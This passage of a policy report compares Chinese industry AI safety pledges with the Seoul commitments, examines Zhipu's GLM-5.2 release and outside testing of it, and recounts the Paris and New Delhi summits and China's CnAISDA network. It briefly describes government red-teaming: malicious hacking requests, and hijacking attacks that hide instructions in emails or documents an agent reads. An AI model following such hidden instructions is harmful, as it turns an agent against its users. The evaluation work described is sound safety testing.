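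The signatories include nearly all the companies missing from the Seoul list. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed. DeepSeek and a ByteDance subsidiary also signed, but they appear under their registered names, "Beijing DeepQuest" and "Beijing Volcano Engine". The remaining eight are Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The most important company missing is Moonshot, which has signed neither pledge. Its Kimi models were among the strongest in China by 2026.

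The alliance's text has six commitments. Companies promise to set up safety teams under a named leader, test models before releasing or updating them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and research frontier safety. Singer found some of the wording identical to the Seoul text's and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the alliance's. The two pledges differ most on dangerous models.

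| Subject | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", without further definition |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Reduce the risk or, in the extreme, do not develop or release the model | A process for identifying and reducing risks, with no promise to stop |
| Document to publish | A safety framework by February 2025 | Information on abilities, limitations and risks, with no date |
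| Focus of testing | Severe and novel threats | General abilities, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Open release of models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Data and infrastructure | Mainly the protection of unreleased weights | Poisoned training data, user privacy, encryption and regular simulated attacks |

A company could keep all of the Chinese promises without checking whether its model helps someone make a biological weapon. The closest the pledge comes to addressing loss of control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. However, it covers open release, which the Seoul commitments do not address even though Meta and Mistral had published model weights before they signed. It is also more practical about ordinary security failures, which are more likely to affect a hospital or bank that uses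 one of these models.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version of the commitments on behalf of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, republished the text in Chinese and English. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", but it omits the earlier phrase about uncontrollable elements. These changes make it a little stronger on misuse and, if anything, weaker on loss of control.

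*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader commented below the article that this was misleading. According to the reader, the July document was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed on a CAICT website how they were carrying out the original pledge. The published text supports the first point. It presents the framework as the work of CnAISDA's members and lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence means little.

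The disclosures concern the Chinese pledge, so they do not contradict the finding of Elmgren and colleagues that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. They are also self-reported by the companies. CAICT has promised to follow up with testing as well as disclosure, and testing would provide better evidence.

### Zhipu, from signature to published evidence

Zhipu is the best Chinese test case because it signed both pledges and continues to release powerful models. It has also been more open than its Chinese competitors. It was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the 2026 index to answer the questionnaire, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with some useful arrangements for handling incidents and managing risks from internal use of its models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence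 until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute found no other signatory among the chief executives of the nine companies.

There is little documentation, however. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. By the following summer, the company's overall grade had slipped from D to D-minus, and reviewers found little evidence that it had engaged with existential risk. Zhipu told the institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could probably afford a larger team.

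On 16 June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, notes that Zhipu had published flattering coding results but none on the model's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking when it acts as an agent, or its safeguards. Clause I commits Zhipu to assess such risks before release, which it may well have done in private, but Clause VII also commits it to be open about how it assesses them.

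CAISI ran its own tests on downloaded copies of GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser and weren't described as malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and less often than other Chinese models. CAISI also tried publicly known hijacking attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads, and none succeeded. A US agency has an obvious interest in the reputation of Chinese models, but these mixed results don't read like an attempt to discredit one.

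Whether GLM-5.2 was too dangerous to release is a separate question. It scored 21% on the browser test, which measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable hacking model. However, Anthropic can restrict who uses its models, while Zhipu can't restrict or recall a model with open weights. A safety framework would have set out in advance how much hacking ability Zhipu considers acceptable in such a model. Without one, outsiders can test the model but can't compare the results with a limit Zhipu has committed to.

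Zhipu's position seems to be that it follows the government's rules, an approach that one of the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". Those rules are binding and take real effort to meet. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares the registration process to licensing and reports that Chinese regulators registered 238 generative AI systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302. But the required tests mostly concern content, discrimination and other domestic matters, not the dangers that the Seoul commitments address.

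### Common practice or publicity

Singer was hopeful about the pledges in January 2025 because developers in both countries had promised to test their models for dangers and be open about their limitations, while their governments could agree on very little. Singer also thought the Chinese pledge fit a pattern. Beijing often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one, as it did with its Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before Bletchley Park. Such promises have led to law before, when the alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer hoped many more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, but only MiniMax and 01.AI did.

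The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treated the same pledge as a perfect example of "imagined convergence", in which foreigners see their own concerns in Chinese documents. Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It can refer to a leaked database or politically unwelcome content as easily as to a model that escapes human control. CAICT's translators used two English words for it in the title of the 2025 framework. The China Media Project urged caution about the belief, expressed by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

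The best evidence for convergence comes from outside the companies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute and studied risks similar to those that British and American testers examine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports later tests covering deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, as well as trials of ways to reduce these dangers. Chinese researchers therefore do study the risks that the Seoul commitments describe, but the laboratory is not a signatory, and its framework does not bind Zhipu or anyone else.

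The sceptical view has held up better as a description of the companies. None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published a framework, and missing the deadline had no consequences for them. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about ten times as much by July. In 2025, Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project warned against letting companies profit from the "reputational benefits" of safety promises they don't keep. His warning was about all the signatories, and the American retreat from pause pledges has made it more apt.

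Approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU give American developers another reason to publish their frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute connects their fuller frameworks with those deadlines. Chinese developers would probably publish too if Beijing told them to. Singer suspected that officials there saw red lines as too restrictive when they wanted to show support for AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. If they still think so, Zhipu has little reason to publish limits that its government hasn't asked for.

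## Paris, 2025: China signs, the United States declines

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, China endorsed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused to, although both had signed a far more alarming text at Bletchley Park fifteen months earlier. Also in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), their counterpart to the state testing bodies that Britain, the United States and others had set up since 2023.

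### Why France widened the agenda

France chaired the summit with India and gave it five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Public-interest AI means data, tools and computing power that companies have little commercial reason to provide and that anyone can use for purposes such as health or education. The dangers that had filled the agenda at Bletchley Park were now one of several topics under "trust". Fortune (2025) reported that Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for AI, promised a tone that was "neither catastrophising, nor naive".

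The summit's motive was partly commercial. France had about 750 AI companies, including Mistral, the best known, and plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres. According to the Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), the organisers hoped the summit would bring investment and make Europe a credible contender in an industry that the United States and China dominate. Macron closed the first day by promoting French electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France.

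The organisers also made a political argument, calling in the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* for AI that serves everyone, with inclusive governance that would "preserve our sovereignty". UN Geneva (2025) reported that António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, told the summit that power over AI lay "in the hands of a few" and asked countries to use the technology to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Most governments will never have a frontier developer to regulate. They can contribute little to discussions of when a model is too dangerous to release, but they have a direct interest in jobs, electricity and access to the technology.

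In preparation for the summit, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months to map the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who wrote the statement, chaired the group.

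All this changed what people talked about. OpenAI executives said that in private meetings, government leaders cared more about getting data centres built in their countries than about safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). This is only modest evidence of the leaders' priorities, since they might naturally raise data centres with a company looking for places to build them. The final text is better evidence. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by Paris for the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan to produce any.

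### Who came

China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, as Xi Jinping's special representative. He was much more senior than Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley Park. Fortune had earlier expected China to send Ding Xuexiang, who ranks higher still. Dang noted in *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit* that Zhang's responsibilities at home include industrial policy.

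Beijing gave a diplomatic reason for sending a higher-ranking official. When Xi visited France in May 2024, China said in a joint declaration that it was willing to take part in the summit. A foreign ministry spokesman called Zhang's trip a step towards carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025). The timing also helped China, because DeepSeek had surprised the American industry by releasing R1 three weeks earlier.

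The United States sent Vice President JD Vance. The new Trump administration had cancelled plans for staff of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested AI models for the government, to attend. The guest list included executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

Reports differ on whether Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, attended. The French presidency spoke of "talks" about hosting him. An Associated Press story in the Indian newspaper DT Next reported that he had been invited but that it was unclear whether he would attend. On the second day, a Chinese business site ran the headline *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (TMTPost, 2025), but the article mentions only an invitation, and other press coverage contradicted the headline. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose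 writer went to several side events, does not include DeepSeek in its list of the Chinese companies that took part.

Liang therefore very probably stayed away, for reasons that aren't public. Chinese authorities reportedly gave AI leaders advice about travel to the United States around that time, but that doesn't explain an absence from France.

### What the Chinese companies did

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments just before the summit opened. Baidu and Lenovo, the computer maker, became founding members of a coalition on the environmental effects of AI, which France launched with two UN agencies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners, including 37 technology companies.

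The coalition's founders include the American companies Nvidia, AMD, IBM and Salesforce. Nvidia and Baidu belong to the same coalition, although US export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which use or build many of the world's largest data centres, are not listed as founders. Members offered dialogue and joint projects, and the announcement sets no limit on energy use. Joining therefore required little of Baidu and Lenovo, which is probably one reason companies from both countries could do it. The coalition's first product was a roadmap for standards on measuring AI's environmental impact.

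China also planned a side event for 11 February, "Progress in AI Technology and its Application", to present its technical advances and its approach to regulation. The speakers included Xue Lan, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. He told Global Times that DeepSeek had broken the monopoly of a few large companies and strengthened China's role at the summit. He also welcomed France's wider agenda as a broader platform for countries to take part in AI development and governance.

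Otherwise, according to Geopolitechs, the official Chinese delegation kept a low profile.

### What the statement contains

The AI Action Summit's statement is officially titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a version that lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

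Other sources give different counts. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, gives 57 states. They may have used another copy of the text, which lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. That copy also lists 15 signatories that aren't countries, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64.

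The signatories set six priorities: widening access to AI, keeping it open and trustworthy, encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration, making AI good for workers, making it sustainable for the planet, and increasing international cooperation on governing it. A note on one copy limits the statement to civilian uses, as at earlier summits.

France, Germany, India, Kenya and five other countries launched a platform to support public-interest AI, and the French government announced a $400 million endowment for it. The International Energy Agency was to run an observatory on AI's energy use. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and set up an independent scientific panel.

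The statement's passage on safety is three sentences long. Signatories commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The statement describes nothing else as a risk. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, which the same governments had discussed at the two previous summits.

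Beijing had several reasons to like the text. It supports AI capacity in developing countries and gives the UN a large role. It favours open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each government free to apply its own rules. It also lists China's 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next milestones for AI.

The text also calls for AI based on human rights, yet China signed it. This makes it even less likely that human rights language was the reason China did not join the ministers' statement at Seoul. The Seoul statement's passages on outside evaluations of models, which have no equivalent in the Paris text, seem a better explanation.

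### Why the United States and Britain refused

Negotiators had expected both the United States and China to sign. On 5 February, Reuters reported that a non-binding text with both countries' signatures was under negotiation. All EU member states had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), so the wording was largely settled several days before Vance spoke. France and India secured China's signature but not those of the United States or the United Kingdom (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

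The US government does not seem to have published a reason for not signing. Vance did not mention the statement in his speech, so any explanation has to be inferred from his general argument. He objected to regulation that holds back AI companies and to foreign rules that burden American ones. The statement imposes no rules, but it endorses UN governance, sustainability and gender equality, and the Trump administration had turned against all three in its first weeks.

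Britain did give a reason for not signing. A government spokesperson said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address AI's effects on national security. Agence Europe reported that London also cited the "national interest". Britain's stated complaint that the statement did too little differed from Vance's concern about government overreach.

The British explanation is consistent with other decisions from the same month. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, shifting its emphasis toward security. It also supported the coalition on sustainable AI, so the environmental agenda can't have been the problem. But the Bletchley Declaration was vague about governance too, and Britain had built most of its AI politics around it. Joining the United States in refusing to sign also spared the British government an early disagreement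 with the new administration. It may have had both reasons, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

### Vance's argument

Vance began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In the rest of the speech, which lasts about 15 minutes and is transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes a fairly coherent argument.

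Vance argued that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them, so any delay would be harmful. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

Vance took his main examples of such regulation from Europe. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online content, forces American companies to police speech, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdens small firms with legal costs. He had heard that some governments were considering tighter rules for American technology companies, and warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept that". He invited other countries to follow the American model and to build the power stations and factories that AI requires.

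Later in the speech, Vance said that those demanding the most aggressive rules were often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When such a company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

Vance's last target was China, though he never named it. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for censorship, surveillance and military intelligence. He compared their AI to the subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment they had exported, and said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He said the administration would protect American chips and models from theft and work with allies to block adversaries' access to AI.

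Vance's point about incumbents is reasonable but limited. A large company can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up can't, so it has less to fear from strict rules and may even welcome them. But the fact that a company benefits from a rule doesn't show whether the danger is real. The point also fits the earlier summits badly, because the promises made at Seoul apply only to developers of the most capable models. The incumbents in Paris weren't pushing for restrictions either, and Pichai told the summit that the biggest risk of AI was missing out.

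Near the end of the speech, Vance said that safety concerns did not "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He did not say who should handle those concerns while governments focused on opportunity, or whether the United States would still discuss them with other countries.

On China, Vance treated AI as a question of which supplier a country should trust. That is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the Bletchley Park summit, that rivals share some dangers and should discuss them even if they never buy each other's products. Donald Trump had sounded more relaxed four days earlier, when he told reporters that DeepSeek was no threat to national security and that the United States would benefit from cheaper AI.

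### How Europe and China responded

European leaders already shared Vance's enthusiasm for building AI, but did not accept that it required them to give up on international governance. On the first day of the summit, Macron complained that Europe was too slow for investors and called on the EU to simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched a €200 billion investment plan, a tenth of it for four very large computing centres. All 27 EU members still signed the statement.

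In a conventional speech, Zhang said China was ready to work with other countries to develop AI, keep it secure and share the results. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese attendees were shocked to hear Vance criticise European regulation, because they had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. A few saw an opening for cooperation between China and the EU, but most doubted it, given how far apart the two are on politics and ideology.

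The bluntest Chinese criticism of Washington came from Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua. She spoke on 10 February, the day before Vance, so she was responding to American policy in general. Fu said that AI might beat humankind if countries faced it separately, and accused the United States of trying to blockade Chinese technology, according to Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025). Her newspaper article that week, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, treated such interference as a safety problem in its own right.

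Fu shared the panel with Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, and poked fun at his report, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. They also disagreed about openly releasing AI models. Fu argued that open release carries risks but lets outsiders find and fix flaws, and that the secrecy of some large companies was more worrying, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, published by CISS, her centre at Tsinghua. Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness makes problems easier to spot. Both points are true, but outside inspection helps mainly with flaws that developers can repair, and much less with a dangerous ability in a model that is already public.

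### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. The British and American institutes test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten jurisdictions had such bodies by the Paris summit, although the newer ones, including France's and India's, paid less attention to catastrophic risk.

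In November 2024, the United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The plan for the network originated at the leaders' session in Seoul, to which the hosts had not invited China. China also had no institute that could join.

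Geopolitechs reported that members of the Chinese delegation saw the network as part of a long American effort to isolate China. They thought it would standardise model testing among Western countries and so create a de facto regulatory system that excluded China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would then build rival standards. The network's members were all on good terms with Washington, though they included non-Western countries such as Kenya and Singapore.

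There was also a practical reason for caution. Testing whether a model can help with an attack requires working out how to get the most dangerous performance from it. American policymakers worry that technical cooperation with China could improve abilities with military uses, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews.

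The founding director of the American institute resigned shortly after Trump took office. The United States had routed $3.8 million of funding for the network through its foreign aid agency, which the administration then largely dismantled. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept many of its functions. The network still ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025. That December it dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes already had, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

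### CnAISDA, China's counterpart

The idea of a Chinese institute became public in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed a suggestion from the US-based physicist Max Tegmark. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years. The party did not explain which risks it meant, but official commentary mentioned employment, privacy and international norms.

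Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement. The government eventually included most of the groups instead of choosing between them.

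CnAISDA made its debut at an official side event of the Paris summit. Its members include:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research centre with state backing
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also has state backing
- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, under the same ministry

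The last of these surprised Singer and colleagues because it works mainly on industrial development and has little record in AI safety. They suggested it might provide administrative support or represent the "development" side of the network. The best-known people involved are Xue, Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who have all warned publicly about severe risks from AI. Fu is not listed on the network's website but has been its chief advocate.

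| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First presented | November 2023 | November 2023 | February 2025 |
| Form | Part of the science ministry | Part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department | Network of existing institutions |
| Resources | £50 million a year and over 100 staff | $10 million in 2024 | No separate staff or budget that outsiders could find in mid-2025 |
| Tests of frontier models | Yes | Yes | Only by individual members |
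| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CnAISDA |

Fu has described CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said that it has government support. Singer and colleagues found the claim of support credible but could not establish which ministry had provided it. CnAISDA can represent Chinese experts abroad, advise officials at home and serve as a point of contact for foreign institutes. It has no known power to demand access to a model, delay a release or set rules for Chinese developers.

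Observers disagree about whether CnAISDA counts as a safety institute. Geopolitechs thought the label was wrong because CnAISDA is a loose network without a secretariat and is "not even a concrete organization". Singer and colleagues found much the same facts but were more willing to call it a safety institute. They pointed out that Canada, France and India had also spread the work among existing bodies, and that CnAISDA is closer than many newer institutes to the original focus on catastrophic risk.

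Their disagreement is mostly about the definition of a safety institute. CnAISDA qualifies if the term means a country's official contact for these risks, but not if it means a body that tests models for the government. The second definition matters more for checking what Chinese companies release, so calling CnAISDA "China's AI safety institute" is misleading without explaining the difference.

The name appears to suit two audiences, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The website existed only in English when Singer and colleagues looked in 2025. Fu said the name was meant to stress the importance of collaboration, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*.

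CnAISDA's founding document proposes a system centred on the United Nations and supported by safety institutes, with scientific agreement on red lines. There is a similar discrepancy between its English and Chinese versions. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. Thresholds were the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. Still, both versions mention existential risk, which the summit's own statement does not, and both call for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. That last aim is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open release.

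CnAISDA has done little in public since. Its most visible activity came in Shanghai in July 2025, when CAICT and its partners presented an expanded set of company safety commitments on CnAISDA's behalf. Singer and colleagues had called the Shanghai conference an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The result was modest, since the commitments were voluntary and the text listed no companies. Members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have published serious tests of frontier risks, but under their own names. As of late 2026, there was no public sign that CnAISDA had tested a model itself or joined the international network.

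The US government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which complicates American dealings with CnAISDA as a whole. Other countries are less constrained. Singapore has worked with the academy on attacking models to find weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations in the past.

### Whether the wider agenda was worth it

Critics thought the Paris summit was a waste of a rare gathering of leaders. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement because it was too vague, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

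An article published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, instead called the summit a success that had clarified the global debate and rebalanced it between distant and present dangers. Tasioulas and colleagues, three Oxford academics, also welcomed the move away from existential threats, but they thought Paris had missed an opportunity for global governance.

The list of signatories partly supports the claim that a wider agenda attracts more countries, though less than the totals suggest. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and 58 endorsed the Paris statement. Six of the original 28 did not sign in Paris: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Of the 36 new signatories, 21 are EU members, and the EU had already endorsed the Bletchley text as a body. The other 15 include South Africa, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal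 and Kazakhstan. France had also invited far more countries than Britain did, so some of the 15 might have signed a safety text if asked.

China's signature is weaker evidence for the defence. China had endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm in 2023, so it did not need a milder text to stay involved, although it probably found this one more useful. India gained more from the change. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, who had not attended the earlier summits, co-chaired the Paris summit and agreed to host the next one.

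Vance arrived determined not to discuss safety, so it would be unfair to blame the agenda for the US refusal to sign. He would probably have objected to a statement about biological weapons and loss of control too. Wildeford predicted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the mood would shift again, and it did. By September 2026, the United States had agreed to hold direct talks with China on AI.

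The critics' argument about the companies is stronger. Sixteen developers had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and most had not fully done so. France could have questioned them about this in front of the other governments and still held its sessions on jobs, energy and public-interest AI. Instead, the signatories only noted that the commitments existed.

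## New Delhi, 2026: both governments sign, China is barely present

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, China and the United States endorsed the same declaration for the first time since Bletchley Park. Neither government seemed to consider it very important. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, described China as "all but absent". Michael Kratsios, the White House science official who led the US delegation, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." India published the declaration the next day, with the United States among the signatories.

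### India's invitation to China

India and China had been on bad terms since 2020, when soldiers from both countries died in a border clash and India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. By late 2025 relations were improving. Narendra Modi had attended a regional summit in Tianjin in August, and direct flights had resumed. In December S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said India had formally invited China to the AI summit, according to Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025). He did not say whether China would come.

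Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, told the newspaper that India hoped to raise its standing by hosting both leading AI powers, and to improve relations with Beijing. According to ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026), Chinese commentators online mostly agreed, but many saw the summit as a bid for visibility by a country still well behind in AI.

Despite the thaw, India did not seem to consider its relationship with China repaired. The Wire (2026) reported that on 14 January India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, met a vice-minister from the Chinese Communist Party's international department and stressed the need for a "right environment" to advance relations.

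The first public sign that China would attend came on 4 February, 12 days before the opening. A consultant who deals with Chinese officials said the Indian embassy in Beijing had been in touch about visas, according to IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties*.

The dates were awkward because the summit's second day, 17 February, was Chinese New Year, when most Chinese companies and universities are closed. The summit also coincided with the start of Ramadan, as Alondra Nelson, an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, pointed out, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. There is no evidence that India chose the week to keep Chinese visitors away.

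### Who came

Before the summit, NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* listed a Chinese delegation of eight, led by Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology. The other seven were from research bodies including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both members of CnAISDA. The list misspells Chen's name, so its other details may also be inexact, and Chinese accounts published after the summit do not mention the other seven.

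Chen did attend, speaking at the plenary session on 19 February and meeting other delegations privately, according to I-AIIG (2026), the institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. Officials from the Chinese foreign ministry, the science ministry and the embassy also attended. The Shaastra magazine article *Scaling the summit* is therefore wrong to report that China sent no delegation because of the holiday. Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher at the Tsinghua institute, travelled with the officials as an expert. He attended working-group meetings and a side event on the science of frontier AI safety, and met experts from Oxford.

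No Chinese AI company is known to have taken part. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes this as incongruous, because open-weight models were a popular subject in New Delhi and Chinese developers make most of the leading ones. The Chinese product that attracted the most attention was a robot dog, which an Indian university had presented as its own work. The organisers removed the university from the exhibition.

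The holiday is probably the main reason that companies and researchers stayed at home, though India's app bans also gave Chinese developers less to gain there. The holiday explains Chen's rank less well, because if a vice-minister could travel, so could someone more senior. China had sent a vice-premier to Paris a year earlier, but it sent a vice-minister to New Delhi, as it had to Bletchley Park. Beijing may have wanted to encourage the thaw without lending India's summit much prestige, but this is a guess.

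The United States also sent a less senior delegation than it had to Paris, where Vice President JD Vance spoke. Kratsios came with Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt and the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Helberg handles economic affairs and Kimmitt handles international trade, which suited a delegation that had come largely to promote American technology.

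### What the declaration contains

Officials had finished almost all of the wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). China could therefore take part in the negotiations without sending many people to New Delhi. Liang Zheng, vice-dean of the Tsinghua institute, was China's expert in one of the summit's seven working groups. According to I-AIIG, he joined several rounds of consultations and made recommendations on the final documents, though it is unclear how many the drafters accepted.

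The declaration has a short passage on each working group's subject: skills, social access, trust, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Each passage describes the benefits in general terms and then "takes note of" or "recognizes" something the working groups prepared. These items include a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools and tests.

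In diplomatic language, to "take note of" a document is to acknowledge that it exists without agreeing to follow it. The declaration takes note of a charter on spreading access to AI, for example, but only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The declaration also uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

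### Why Washington could sign

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding. That can't fully explain the endorsement, because the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. The statement's contents also changed between Paris and New Delhi.

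| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel | Not mentioned |
| Governing AI | International cooperation on governance is one of six priorities | The word "governance" does not appear |
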